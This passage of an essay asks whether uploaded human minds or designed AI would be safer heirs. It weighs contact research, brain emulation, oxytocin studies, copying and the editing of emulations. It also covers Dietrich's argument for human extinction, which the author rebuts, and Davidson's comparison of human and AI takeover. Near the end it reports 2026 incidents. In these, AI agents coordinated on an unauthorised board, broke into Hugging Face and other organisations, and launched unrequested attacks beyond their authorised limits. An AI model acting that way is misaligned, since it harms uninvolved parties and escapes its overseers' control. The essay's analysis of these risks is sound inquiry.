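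Contact has better support than most methods of reducing prejudice, but it works less well where it is most needed. Mousa cites earlier work that found substantially weaker effects on ethnic prejudice than on prejudice against other groups, such as elderly or disabled people. Few of the studies involved groups in conflict. Field experiments have also found that competing against another group, or being near it without speaking, can increase prejudice. In Iraq, however, referees gave no more yellow and red cards when mixed teams played all-Christian teams than in other matches, and the Christians on all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced.

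A person's behaviour towards particular outsiders can change a great deal in two months under favourable conditions. Her attitude to the whole out-group changes much less, and the research gives little reason to expect a short course to shift that attitude.

### Team shirts

Changing whom people count as outsiders may be easier than making them like outsiders more. Psychologists had long found that people notice the race of everyone they meet, apparently automatically. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, doubted that evolution had built this in. According to Scientific American, they reasoned that hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and would rarely have moved home by more than 40 miles, so they would hardly ever have met anyone of another race. But hunter-gatherers did need to know who was allied with whom. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people notice race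 because, in some societies, it happens to be a good clue to alliances.

Researchers test this by looking at the mistakes people make. A participant sees photographs of several people, each paired with a remark, and later has to match the remarks to the faces. If she often credits one Black man's remark to another Black man, but rarely to a white man, she must have been sorting the speakers by race, whether or not she meant to. If she confuses teammates with each other instead, she was sorting them by team. Nobody has to ask her about race, so she has little reason to hide anything.

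In the 2001 experiments, the speakers belonged to rival teams that each included Black and white men. Participants sorted them by team without being told to. When the speakers wore team jerseys, as The Scientist's *The Adaptive Gap* mentions, sorting by team grew stronger and sorting by race weakened. Kurzban and colleagues concluded that attention to race is a reversible by-product of a system for detecting alliances.

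Those teams were in conflict, which left open whether people need an enemy before they will stop sorting by race. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) ran versions in which the groups cooperated peacefully and had no distinguishing clothing. Participants sorted less by race when they saw signs of who was working with whom, and in some versions they stopped sorting by race altogether. The same signs had no effect on how much they sorted by sex, so the drop in sorting by race wasn't just a result of participants running out of attention.

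Sorting someone by race is different from treating him badly because of it. Kurzban and colleagues rightly argue that people can't discriminate by race without first noticing it, but a participant who ignores race for a few minutes in a laboratory may notice it again after leaving. The experiments show that people can quickly start paying less attention to a particular group division, but not that their prejudice also fades.

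The experiments that reduced attention to race always gave participants another way to divide the speakers, by team or alliance. Christians in Iraq came to value Muslims who played in their league, and American twins who became more attached to their religion became less attached to their ethnic group. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group even when it was based only on a supposed preference for Klee or Kandinsky. Who counts as an outsider changes easily. Hostility to outsiders changes more slowly, and it sometimes increases. None of this research tested whether people can stop dividing others into groups altogether, and no experiment has shown whether their readiness to do so can be reduced.

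An upload might therefore come to see biological people as teammates if it worked with them towards a common goal. But contact between groups is supposed to reduce bias most when the groups are equals, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster than its teammates would not be on equal terms with them.

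## One person emulated and copied: which traits the copy would keep

Suppose the Tottenham supporter, whom we can call Ruth, agrees to be uploaded. She is loyal and quick-tempered, kind to people she knows but rude about strangers, and she has never enjoyed hurting anyone. Whether her copy would have the same traits depends on what the engineers record, simulate and choose to change. Making a million copies of her raises new problems, even if every copy is perfect.

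### Recording a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a chatbot trained on somebody's diary. The chatbot could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up.

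The same goes for cruelty that a person has never had occasion to show. A chatbot trained on Ruth's messages would make her jokes about Arsenal, but the messages contain no evidence of how she would behave in a riot, because she has never been in one. A faithful emulation should behave in a riot as she would, because it would reproduce her brain.

Engineers would record the activity of Ruth's neurons while she was alive, map her brain's structure after her death, and build a model that matches both and runs in a real or simulated body. The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

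The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in this way is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up at least two trillion gigabytes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking it by hand another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer software has brought the cost of checking close to that of imaging, at least for pieces of a cubic millimetre or so.

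Recording a living brain may be the harder part. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a tiny worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Engineers would therefore have to infer how most of Ruth's neurons behave from what they look like, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they filled the gaps with values typical of other people, the copy might keep Ruth's memories but have a temper partly like other people's.

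### What a fly's wiring leaves out

Researchers have got furthest in emulating small animals such as insects. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the wiring of one female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons, in a simulated body. They didn't train the network, and every neuron followed the same simple rule for when to fire, with settings from an earlier model. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached only 18%. A good deal of a fly's behaviour therefore seems to follow from its wiring.

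The model also had errors. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which the fly uses to learn about odours, respond to any one smell. In the model 68% did, and largely the same cells responded to different smells, until Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of connections to 15%. A neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells in a real fly excited them in the model, because software had misidentified the chemical it releases. Another neuron makes a real fly turn towards the side on which it fires, but in the model it made the legs on that side work harder, which turns the simulated body the other way.

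Anyone would notice if an emulated fly turned the wrong way. A similar error in Ruth's copy could be much harder to spot if it affected, say, how quickly she calms down after an insult, because her friends would think she was in a bad mood. Nobody has a human emulation to check for such errors.

### Oxytocin as a test

Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models still largely ignore neuromodulation, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, describe a case where this would matter. When rat pups suckle, the mother's oxytocin-producing brain cells release some of the hormone around themselves. This slowly primes the cells until they fire together in bursts and the milk flows. The wiring diagram would look the same before and after, though the network now behaves differently. Leng and colleagues quote a neuroscientist's warning against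 reading a wiring diagram "as if it were a set of instructions".

Oxytocin is a good test case for Ruth because psychologists have linked it directly to group bias. *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, 2010) reported three experiments in which men took either oxytocin or a placebo, without knowing which, and then made choices that affected how much money they, their own group and a rival group received. Men who had taken oxytocin trusted and cooperated with their own group more. They were also more aggressive towards the rival group in defence, but not in attack. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) reported that the hormone increased favouritism towards one's own group and, to a lesser extent, hostility to outsiders.

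If these findings are right, a copy of Ruth without oxytocin would be less loyal to its own side and less ready to defend it, and engineers could adjust the copy's loyalty by changing the dose.

But oxytocin research has a poor replication record. Much of the interest in oxytocin came from a 2005 study which found that it made people more trusting. According to Leng and colleagues, a 2015 review counted six failed attempts to repeat that finding. In 2020 a large study, which the senior author of the original helped to plan, also failed to confirm that oxytocin generally increases trust. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* points out that this study did find an effect in people who were not very trusting to begin with, but an effect that appears only in a subgroup needs separate confirmation. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues,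 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat another result, in which people who took oxytocin were less careful to seal an envelope of confidential information about themselves.

The findings about groups are inconsistent too. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) had 480 men play a contest between attacking and defending groups. The men who took oxytocin contributed less to attacks but coordinated them better, which fits poorly with the idea that oxytocin affects only defence. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* reports nearly the opposite of the 2011 result. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants’ responses to outgroup acceptance* suggests that the effect depends on how outsiders behave, because oxytocin seemed to increase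 trust after a friendly encounter and strengthen the reaction to rejection.

Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, tested 204 Israeli students, half of them women. Most earlier studies had tested only men. The students played in pairs against another pair. Each could keep two units of money or invest them, and if one pair had more investors, both its members received five units. Oxytocin had no clear overall effect on how often people invested, though women who took it invested less. Among men who took the placebo, those whose testosterone rose during the game invested more, and oxytocin removed that link. If this interaction is real, engineers would need to simulate several hormones together. But the link with testosterone only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and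 Cherki and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

We could learn little about Ruth's copy even from a reliable result, because all these experiments gave extra oxytocin to people who already had a normal supply. The usual dose is close to the total amount in the human pituitary gland, and it raises the level in the blood far above normal. Leng and colleagues point out that some of the effects on the brain may be reactions to what the hormone does elsewhere in the body. If so, a copy that reproduced every neuron in Ruth's brain correctly would still lack those effects if it had no body.

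Mice bred to lack oxytocin look after their young normally, but they spend as long investigating a mouse they have met before as they do a stranger, which suggests that they don't recognise it. A tiny injection of oxytocin into the brain corrects this. If people were similar, a copy of Ruth without oxytocin might keep her opinion of Arsenal supporters in general but lose her sense that the one at the next desk was her friend. This extrapolates a long way from mice, but it shows that leaving out oxytocin, the "love hormone", need not make somebody milder or less attached to her side.

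The engineers would also need to know where Ruth's oxytocin receptors are. Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, have them in different parts of the brain from montane voles, which don't. Electron microscopes reveal little about receptors, though newer methods that preserve molecular labels might show more. A scan could therefore miss this lasting part of Ruth, while the engineers would choose how much oxytocin her simulated brain has.

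### Trait by trait

The table covers the case where the engineers get enough of this right for Ruth's friends to recognise her. It gives a verdict on whether the copy would keep each trait, and why.

| Trait | What the copy would keep | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | Kept unchanged | Trivial labels trigger it, and people's levels of it are fairly stable over ten years | High |
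| Out-group hostility | Kept but dormant | It depends mainly on threat, which the copy may or may not face | Moderate |
| Dehumanization | Kept unchanged for groups she already looks down on, dormant for new ones | Her opinions of particular groups are learned, and she would remember them | Moderate |
| Everyday sadism | Kept unchanged if she had it, which Ruth did not | It seems to be a stable personality trait, though the pleasure needs working reward chemistry | Moderate |
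| Learned enjoyment of violence | Dormant in Ruth; in a former fighter, dependent on what is simulated | Ruth has at most the capacity, and a fighter's thrill may need a pounding heart | Low |

I am most confident that the copy would keep in-group bias, because it seems to depend least on a person's bodily state. *Is there prejudice from thin air?* (Dang, Ekim and colleagues, 2020) tried to repeat a finding that anger creates automatic bias between groups that experimenters have just invented. The 99 participants strongly favoured their own group whatever emotion they were feeling, and anger made no difference. A calmer copy of Ruth would therefore probably still take sides. I am less sure how strong her bias would be, since that could easily shift with the chemistry.

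Hostility is less certain, because nobody knows how threatened an upload would feel, and the response to threat involves bodily reactions that the engineers might leave out. The moderate rating is for the claim that the copy would be ready to become hostile, and doesn't cover how much provocation that would take.

Dehumanization is harder to predict for groups that Ruth has no opinion about yet. She may never have thought about whether software is fully human, and her copy, being software, would have an obvious reason to think it is.

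### A million Ruths

A rare trait stays rare in an ordinary population because people differ, but copying one person can give it to every copy. If 7% of people are sadists and engineers copy one person at random, there is a 93% chance that none of the copies is a sadist and a 7% chance that all of them are. This makes the choice of whom to copy far more important than an ordinary hiring decision.

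The people choosing whom to upload might not select for kindness. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) predicted that if scanning were expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. Investors would pay to copy capable people who would work for very low wages, and would prefer those with "the most extreme and pliable values". Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* lists ways such selection could affect uploads' character. Productive people tend to be cooperative and law-abiding, and if most uploads are around 50, they may be less keen on war than younger people. But if scanning children became profitable, ruthless countries and psychopathic parents would have an advantage, and psychopathy runs in families. Oesterheld warns that arguments like these should shift our expectations by a few percentage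 points at most.

Copying also creates new groups, most obviously the family of copies of one person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour families whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the rest. A business that can save a worker when she is fresh and alert, run a copy for an hour's work and then delete it would outcompete one whose workers object to being deleted. Shulman then imagines a nuclear war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's people. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but it might be no worse than routine deletions for a family of copies that can replace its dead from saved versions.

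Groups of copies would lack the obstacle that made parochial altruism hard to explain in foragers. Under Bowles's condition for altruism to spread through war, it can spread despite larger sacrifices by altruists when F, the share of inherited variation that lies between groups, is larger. If every group consists of copies of one person, its members inherit the same traits, so all the variation lies between groups and F reaches its maximum of 1. The condition then holds however much each altruist sacrifices, provided that groups sometimes fight and altruists help them win. The formula is only a rough guide, because Bowles derived it for genes and copies would grow apart as they had different experiences. But Shulman points out that a family could prevent this by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies of the same saved version.

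Families of copies might also quarrel. Hanson expected some to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and thought that an upload with a million copies would try harder to be different from them. The nasty neighbour experiments suggest the same, since people fought harder against compatriots they felt they were competing with for scarce resources. Ruth's copies would all be qualified for the same jobs, and whether they saw one another as sisters or rivals might depend mostly on who employed them.

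Uploads might also turn on biological people. Hanson compares this danger to the danger that short people will rise up and kill tall people. Short people could do it but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting uploads live and work among everyone else and warns against treating them as property.

Differences in speed would make that advice hard to follow. Hanson imagines uploads that think about 260 times faster than biological people. They would mostly talk to other fast uploads, and he expects communities to settle on a common speed. He also thinks some uploads might seem like gods to others. Fast and slow uploads could then become separate peoples even if they were copies of the same woman, and the slow ones would have good reason to feel threatened.

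### Editing Ruth

Because an emulation is software, engineers could alter it, test it and restore an earlier version. Shulman expects people to alter emulations in ways that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes, and to put copies through staged situations to test their loyalties. Once engineers can do this, leaving Ruth unchanged is also a decision, and they would share responsibility for whatever her temper led to.

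The case for removing cruelty is strongest for sadism. Someone who stopped enjoying other people's pain would seem to lose nothing worth having, and a sadist with power over millions could do terrible harm. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a similar argument about biological people in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that our moral instincts evolved in small groups and cannot cope with technology that lets a few people harm millions. They conclude that we should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including drugs and genetic changes if they prove safe. The argument is stronger for uploads, because they could have more power than any biological person and because engineers could undo a mistake by going back to the saved version.

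Engineers could also test uploads more thoroughly than anyone can test a biological candidate. A sadist can lie on a questionnaire, and a peacetime test may miss someone who would learn to enjoy killing. Engineers could put a copy of Ruth through a simulated war, see how it changed her, and then decide whether to use the saved original. Each new copy would remember nothing of the earlier tests, so she could not learn to cheat. But she would know that she was an upload and might well suspect that the war was staged.

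The main practical worry is that loyalty and love would disappear along with hostility. Most of the evidence suggests that attachment and hostility are at least partly separate. In the token games, most people helped their own side without paying to harm the other, and German twins' patriotism and prejudice had separate genetic influences. Dang and colleagues found strong favouritism towards invented groups but little hostility to the other side. The review *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more (α, in the terms of the token games) but doesn't change their feelings about outsiders (γ). I would put little weight on this finding, given oxytocin's record.

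None of this shows that an engineer could remove hostility and leave love intact. Traits can vary separately between people and still depend on the same part of the brain. You can't tell much about how well someone juggles from her handwriting, but if she injures her hand she will do both badly. Nobody has found a part of the brain that produces only hostility. Love and hostility are also connected in practice, because people fight to protect those they love. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) describes competition in which men acted against a rival group to protect their own side. If engineers removed Ruth's willingness to harm anybody, she might love her children as much as before but fail to defend them.

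John Harris objects to moral enhancement on more general grounds. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argues that being good requires the freedom to do wrong, and that virtue often needs the same dispositions that lead to wickedness. For example, the same disposition may make someone angry at a bully and at a rival fan. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone made kinder by drugs would be no less free than someone who was kind by nature.

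I think they are right about sadism. Most people don't enjoy torturing others, and nobody regards them as less free for it. Harris has the better case on anger and loyalty, because a ruler who could not be angry at injustice would be a poor guardian of anyone's future. His point about freedom also applies if engineers intervene whenever an upload is about to choose badly, as Emma's makers do in Bradley and Saad's example, because an upload who is only ever allowed one option isn't making a choice.

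Engineers would also bring their own loyalties to the work. People tend to see their own side's anger as justified and the other side's as hatred, so an engineer who meant to remove only hostility might leave in any hostility she shared.

It is also hard to say who could consent. Ruth might agree to the changes before the scan, but the copy would have to live with them. The copy's approval afterwards would not settle whether she consented, since engineers who can change her temper can also change what she approves of. They could ask an unedited copy first, but if she refused, they would have to leave her as she is, delete her or edit her against her will.

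The testing may be the worst part. To find out what would make Ruth cruel, engineers would have to frighten, humiliate and provoke copies of her, perhaps thousands of times, and delete those that turned out badly. If the copies can suffer, this would be crueler than anything Ruth had ever done to anyone.

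## Dietrich and Davidson on whether AI could be a better heir than humans

If engineers have to rewrite Ruth's temper before they can trust her copy with power, they might do better to leave her out of it and build a mind that never had a temper. The philosopher Eric Dietrich made this case in 2001 and revised it ten years later for a book on machine ethics. Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, also concludes that once such minds exist, humans should die out. His argument runs like this:

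1. People have a duty to become more moral, because they do horrible things to one another and to animals every day.
2. Evolution gave people strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and these lead ordinary people to abuse stepchildren, hate outsiders and commit rape.
3. Education and a good upbringing cannot remove what evolution put there, so people will never become much better than they are.
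4. Machines would have no such past. Engineers could give them what is good in us, above all sympathy, and leave out the rest.
5. So we should build the machines and then bring about our own extinction.

The argument is about ordinary people. Dietrich sets aside Hitler and Pol Pot, whose kind of evil he thinks science cannot yet explain.

Even if every other step were right, a duty to become better does not imply a duty to make way for somebody better. A father who keeps losing his temper with his children ought to learn patience, but that doesn't mean he ought to find them a calmer father and then die. Dietrich could reply that the amount of harm matters more than who causes it, but then he would also have to count the harm of ending humanity, which he never does.

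### Is hatred hardwired?

Dietrich says that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral", but also hardwired to be moral. He relies on selection between groups to explain group hatred, as Choi and Bowles did in their simulation of early war. He thinks the tendency to hate outsiders is genetic, but which groups a person hates is accidental.

The evidence supports about half of this. People favour their own side for trivial reasons, which suggests they are born ready to do so, although the genes in the simulation were invented. But the token games showed that favouring your own side isn't the same as hating the other, and bonobos mostly tolerate neighbouring groups.

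His example of child abuse has a similar weakness. He says that the best predictor of whether somebody will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather, and he compares stepfathers with langurs, monkeys whose males kill the infants when they take over a troop. Even if stepfathers are several times as dangerous as fathers, most never harm a child, so the statistic is poor evidence of an urge that every man has.

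He offers almost no evidence for the third step. He says that education and correct upbringing "pretty obviously" don't work, but he has just used slavery as an example of moral progress. Whole societies once thought slavery decent, and now it is illegal everywhere, though still widespread. The long fall in Americans' anti-gay bias and the mixed football teams in Iraq also suggest that people can improve. A readiness that everybody shares can remain while people's behaviour changes a great deal.

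*After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich's 2007 popular version of the argument, makes the weaker claim that teaching would either fail or require draconian measures. This claim is easier to defend, but even draconian teaching would be a milder remedy than extinction.

A modest version of the third step is still defensible. Nobody has shown how to remove people's readiness to take sides, and improvements can reverse. These are good reasons to want strong institutions, and perhaps to consider a different heir, but they don't show a limit to how much people can improve morally.

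### Would machines care about anyone?

Dietrich accepts that intelligence alone makes nobody kind, since plenty of people are both clever and evil. His answer is what he calls the Copernican turn, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. A child makes this turn when she learns that other people have fears and hopes like hers, and concludes that since she matters, they matter too. Dietrich thinks humans have been making it for 200,000 years and haven't finished.

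Dietrich argues that a machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, because we are machines of a kind and we are conscious. He thinks it would feel sympathy once it recognised that others matter. It would see that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea, and he expects that it would not kill us.

The claim about consciousness is weak, because machines need not do things the way living creatures do. Every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes don't. The step from recognising others to caring about them is weaker still. Dietrich counts sympathy as part of the Copernican turn, so he can't also use the turn to explain where sympathy comes from. If the turn only means understanding that others have feelings, it doesn't guarantee sympathy. A sadist understands that his victim suffers, and a machine might likewise understand human pain perfectly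 and have no wish to prevent it.

One approach the 2007 article suggests is for engineers to program the machines with our best moral theories. But Dietrich points out that philosophers still can't say whether the rightness of an act depends on its results or lies in the act itself, and he expects the machines won't know either. The engineers would have to pick a theory without knowing whether it was true.

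The other way is to work out which algorithms govern the human mind and remove the parts that make people behave abominably. This is very close to uploading, because the result would be an edited emulation of a human mind, with the same risk of losing love along with hostility. Such a machine would still inherit the traits that humans evolved, except those the engineers had managed to delete.

Dietrich also considers whether a planet of good machines would be worth leaving behind. One possible objection is that minds raised only on science would feel no awe, and so would be good but create nothing. He replies that the problems of philosophy would astonish them as they astonish us. He may be right, but in giving this answer he concedes that an heir needs more than an absence of cruelty.

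If the machines really were kinder than people, they would think people matter too, so it is hard to see why they would want us gone. Dietrich's main reason in 2007 for wanting humans replaced was the damage we do to other species, and he cited biologists who thought that up to a fifth of all species could become extinct within 30 years. But machines wise enough to inherit the planet could presumably stop us from ruining it without getting rid of us.

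### Who would be worse with absolute power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks a narrower question: whether it would be worse for a human to use AI to take over the world or for AI itself to take over. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note published to get feedback, he leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse, but he does not recommend that anyone die out.

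He begins by comparing what shaped humans and AI. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and often cruelty. Growing up in a society corrects some of this, but parents and teachers can't watch a child all day or see her thoughts. AI developers have more control, because they can record what a model does and much of its thinking. They train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. The raters reward answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. Davidson described the models of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical", and expected future ones to keep living up to human moral standards better than humans do.

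However, neither a human nor an AI that seized power would be typical of its kind. Davidson thinks a human who seizes absolute power is likely to be self-obsessed, with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. An AI that seized power would have escaped its makers' control, so its training must have failed in some respect. But he thinks taking over has more to do with a lack of respect for laws and other people's freedom than with bad goals. An AI could have roughly the goals its makers intended and still not see why it should wait for permission.

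He then adds that humans may hurt people out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to, a difference that matters a great deal for uploads. In humans' favor, he notes that many rulers mistreat people to stay in power, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less need to. That would make a greedy or frightened ruler safer, but not a sadist, who would have more victims than ever and nobody to stop him.

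### Davidson's own doubts

Davidson worries that his comparison of averages could mislead, because we know the range of human values fairly well, while an AI's could turn out to be almost anything. As an invented example, suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, AI scores follow one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, and anyone who scores below 40 tries to seize power. About 16% of humans and 25% of AIs would try. The humans who tried would average about 35, and the AIs about 22. So AIs would have better values on average, but those that tried to seize power would have much worse values than the humans who did.

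Davidson doubts that a cut-off on values is the right way to think about this, because a good mind might seize power and a bad one might not. He also expects AIs to care about things that humans would recognise, because AIs and humans seem to divide the world into similar concepts.

He also worries that future models will spend much less of their training learning to be kind. Developers are running out of internet text, so they increasingly train models on automated tasks such as writing software or playing games, where a program checks whether the task succeeded. This rewards productive habits like making progress every minute and doing nothing unnecessary. An AI with only those habits might fill the future with well-organised activity that nobody would value. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive, and suggests training software-writing models in a simulated company where they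 have to treat colleagues and customers decently.

### The replies

Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew long replies on the forum LessWrong. One commenter said that reading the note had led him to think the human would probably be better than the AI.

Several objections concerned training. One critic pointed out that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, such as looking for rulers instead of tumours, and saw no reason why an AI's mistaken goals should make sense to humans. Someone else replied that although an AI that cares about rulers cares about the wrong thing, "ruler" is an ordinary human concept, so the example doesn't count against Davidson's claim about concepts. The critic accepted this but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, though he admitted that he knew of no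 strong evidence for this.

Another objection was that chatbots have never faced the temptations that humans face. People talk more kindly than they act, and an AI that could gain something might behave much as we do. A commenter who had seen models play simulated games of generosity guessed that the most generous model was probably kinder than the median Westerner and that most others were about the same or slightly worse. But a model has no use for money, so its generosity is much weaker evidence than that of the German students who gave up real money in the token games. In Davidson's favour, an AI company has far more reputation at stake than any individual, because one model's misbehaviour reflects on millions of copies.

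The commenters also argued about extinction. One side said that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want love or everyone cowering before them. Even a tyrant therefore has a reason to keep some people alive, and while people are alive things may improve. An opponent replied that a tyrant might find AIs better company. An uploaded tyrant could also surround himself with other uploads and do without biological people altogether.

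### Taking power and receiving it

Davidson compares a human and an AI that have each seized power. With uploads, people would instead be choosing whom to entrust with the future. Nobody would knowingly choose a narcissist or an AI whose training had failed, so most of the penalty Davidson applies to both sides disappears. The choice then depends on how good the typical candidate is and whether the people choosing can spot a bad one.

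Davidson's argument favours AI on the first point. Humans probably have the advantage on the second, because a person of 50 has spent decades among spouses, colleagues and creditors who can describe how she behaves when things go badly. An AI's developers may have far more data on its behaviour, but mostly from situations in which it had little power. A similar doubt applies to an upload, since the people who vouched for Ruth knew her when she needed their goodwill, and her copy might not need it.

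### What AI agents did in 2026

Davidson's premise that current models are nicer than people was about chatbots in conversation. Since then, companies have set AI agents to work on their own for long periods, and some of these agents have behaved badly.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

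Other incidents were similar. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because of mistakes in the company's test setup. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

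These incidents count against Davidson's premise, though they don't reverse it. The agents in July were taking a hacking test, an unusual setting, and about 500 of them did not join in. But the others did real harm to a company that had done nothing to them, for something as trivial as a test score. Davidson feared that automated training would produce this kind of single-mindedness. The incident also weakens his claim that developers can keep a close watch on their models. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

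None of the reports describes an agent that hurt people out of enjoyment or hatred. The record so far is therefore consistent with Davidson's view on sadism and revenge, but that record is short, and indifference can also do enormous damage.

### How cruel people reach power

The people who end up in charge are usually not typical humans. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines dictators and four overlapping traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler reportedly repeatedly watched a film of men who had tried to kill him dying in agony. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with such traits may be over-represented among political, military and business leaders, partly because many of them crave power and the traits may help them get it.

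Althaus and Baumann acknowledge limits to this explanation. Historians may find more signs of cruelty in rulers who did great harm than in equally cruel ones who did not. They also cite Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius as autocrats who did fairly well by their people. Instability and extreme ideologies may matter more than anybody's personality. But they think personality matters a good deal where one person rules alone, and that uploading would make it matter more because an uploaded dictator might never die.

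Althaus and Baumann recommend screening the first people to be uploaded, because those people could shape everything that follows. The most dangerous candidates would be hard to identify, because psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, while those with good self-control stay out of trouble and learn to seem kind. They want tests that nobody can fake, perhaps using brain scans, but admit that none exist yet. They also warn that a government could use such tests to label its opponents psychopaths.

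### One ruler, ten rulers, ten copies

Suppose that 1% of people are sadistic and that sadists are five times as likely as others to gain power. These numbers are made up, but they show how much depends on the number of rulers and on whether they are different people. The chance that a single ruler is sadistic is

(0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.05 / 1.04 ≈ 4.8%

If ten people reach power independently in the same way, the chance that at least one is sadistic is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. The chance that six or more are sadistic, enough to outvote the others, is about two in a million. The table also gives the results if 7% of people are sadistic, the rate psychologists have reported for students, though the students' sadism is much milder than Stalin's.

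| Who rules | If 1% of people are sadistic | If 7% are |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who is sadistic | 4.8% | 27% |
| Ten different people, at least one of them sadistic | 39% | 96% |
| Ten different people, most of them sadistic | 0.0002% | 3% |
| Ten copies of one person, all of them sadistic | 4.8% | 27% |

Ten rulers are safer than one only if they have to decide together. If they divide the world into ten territories instead, there is a 39% chance that a sadist rules at least one of them. A council of ten copies of one person is no safer than that person alone, and the same is true of ten copies of one AI model.

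The tiny chance of a sadistic majority also depends on members making up their own minds. Someone who charmed or bullied his way onto a council might do the same to his colleagues. If each sadist could get two colleagues to vote with him, two sadists would be enough for a majority. The chance of having at least two is about 8%, which would make that council more dangerous than a single ruler.

Althaus and Baumann mention two ways to lower the chance that a single ruler is a sadist. Choosing rulers by lot would remove the advantage that sadists have in gaining power, reducing the chance from 4.8% to 1%. Alternatively, a screening test that caught 80% of sadists and wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else would reduce it to about 1.1%.

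None of this helps with a bias that everybody shares. Ten kind and independent uploads could all favour uploads over biological people, and voting would not correct that. The council would need members from outside the group. Designed AIs are candidates, but they may have biases of their own. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the language models they tested before any further training favoured in-groups and disparaged out-groups, although careful training reduced this.

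### What people have in their favour

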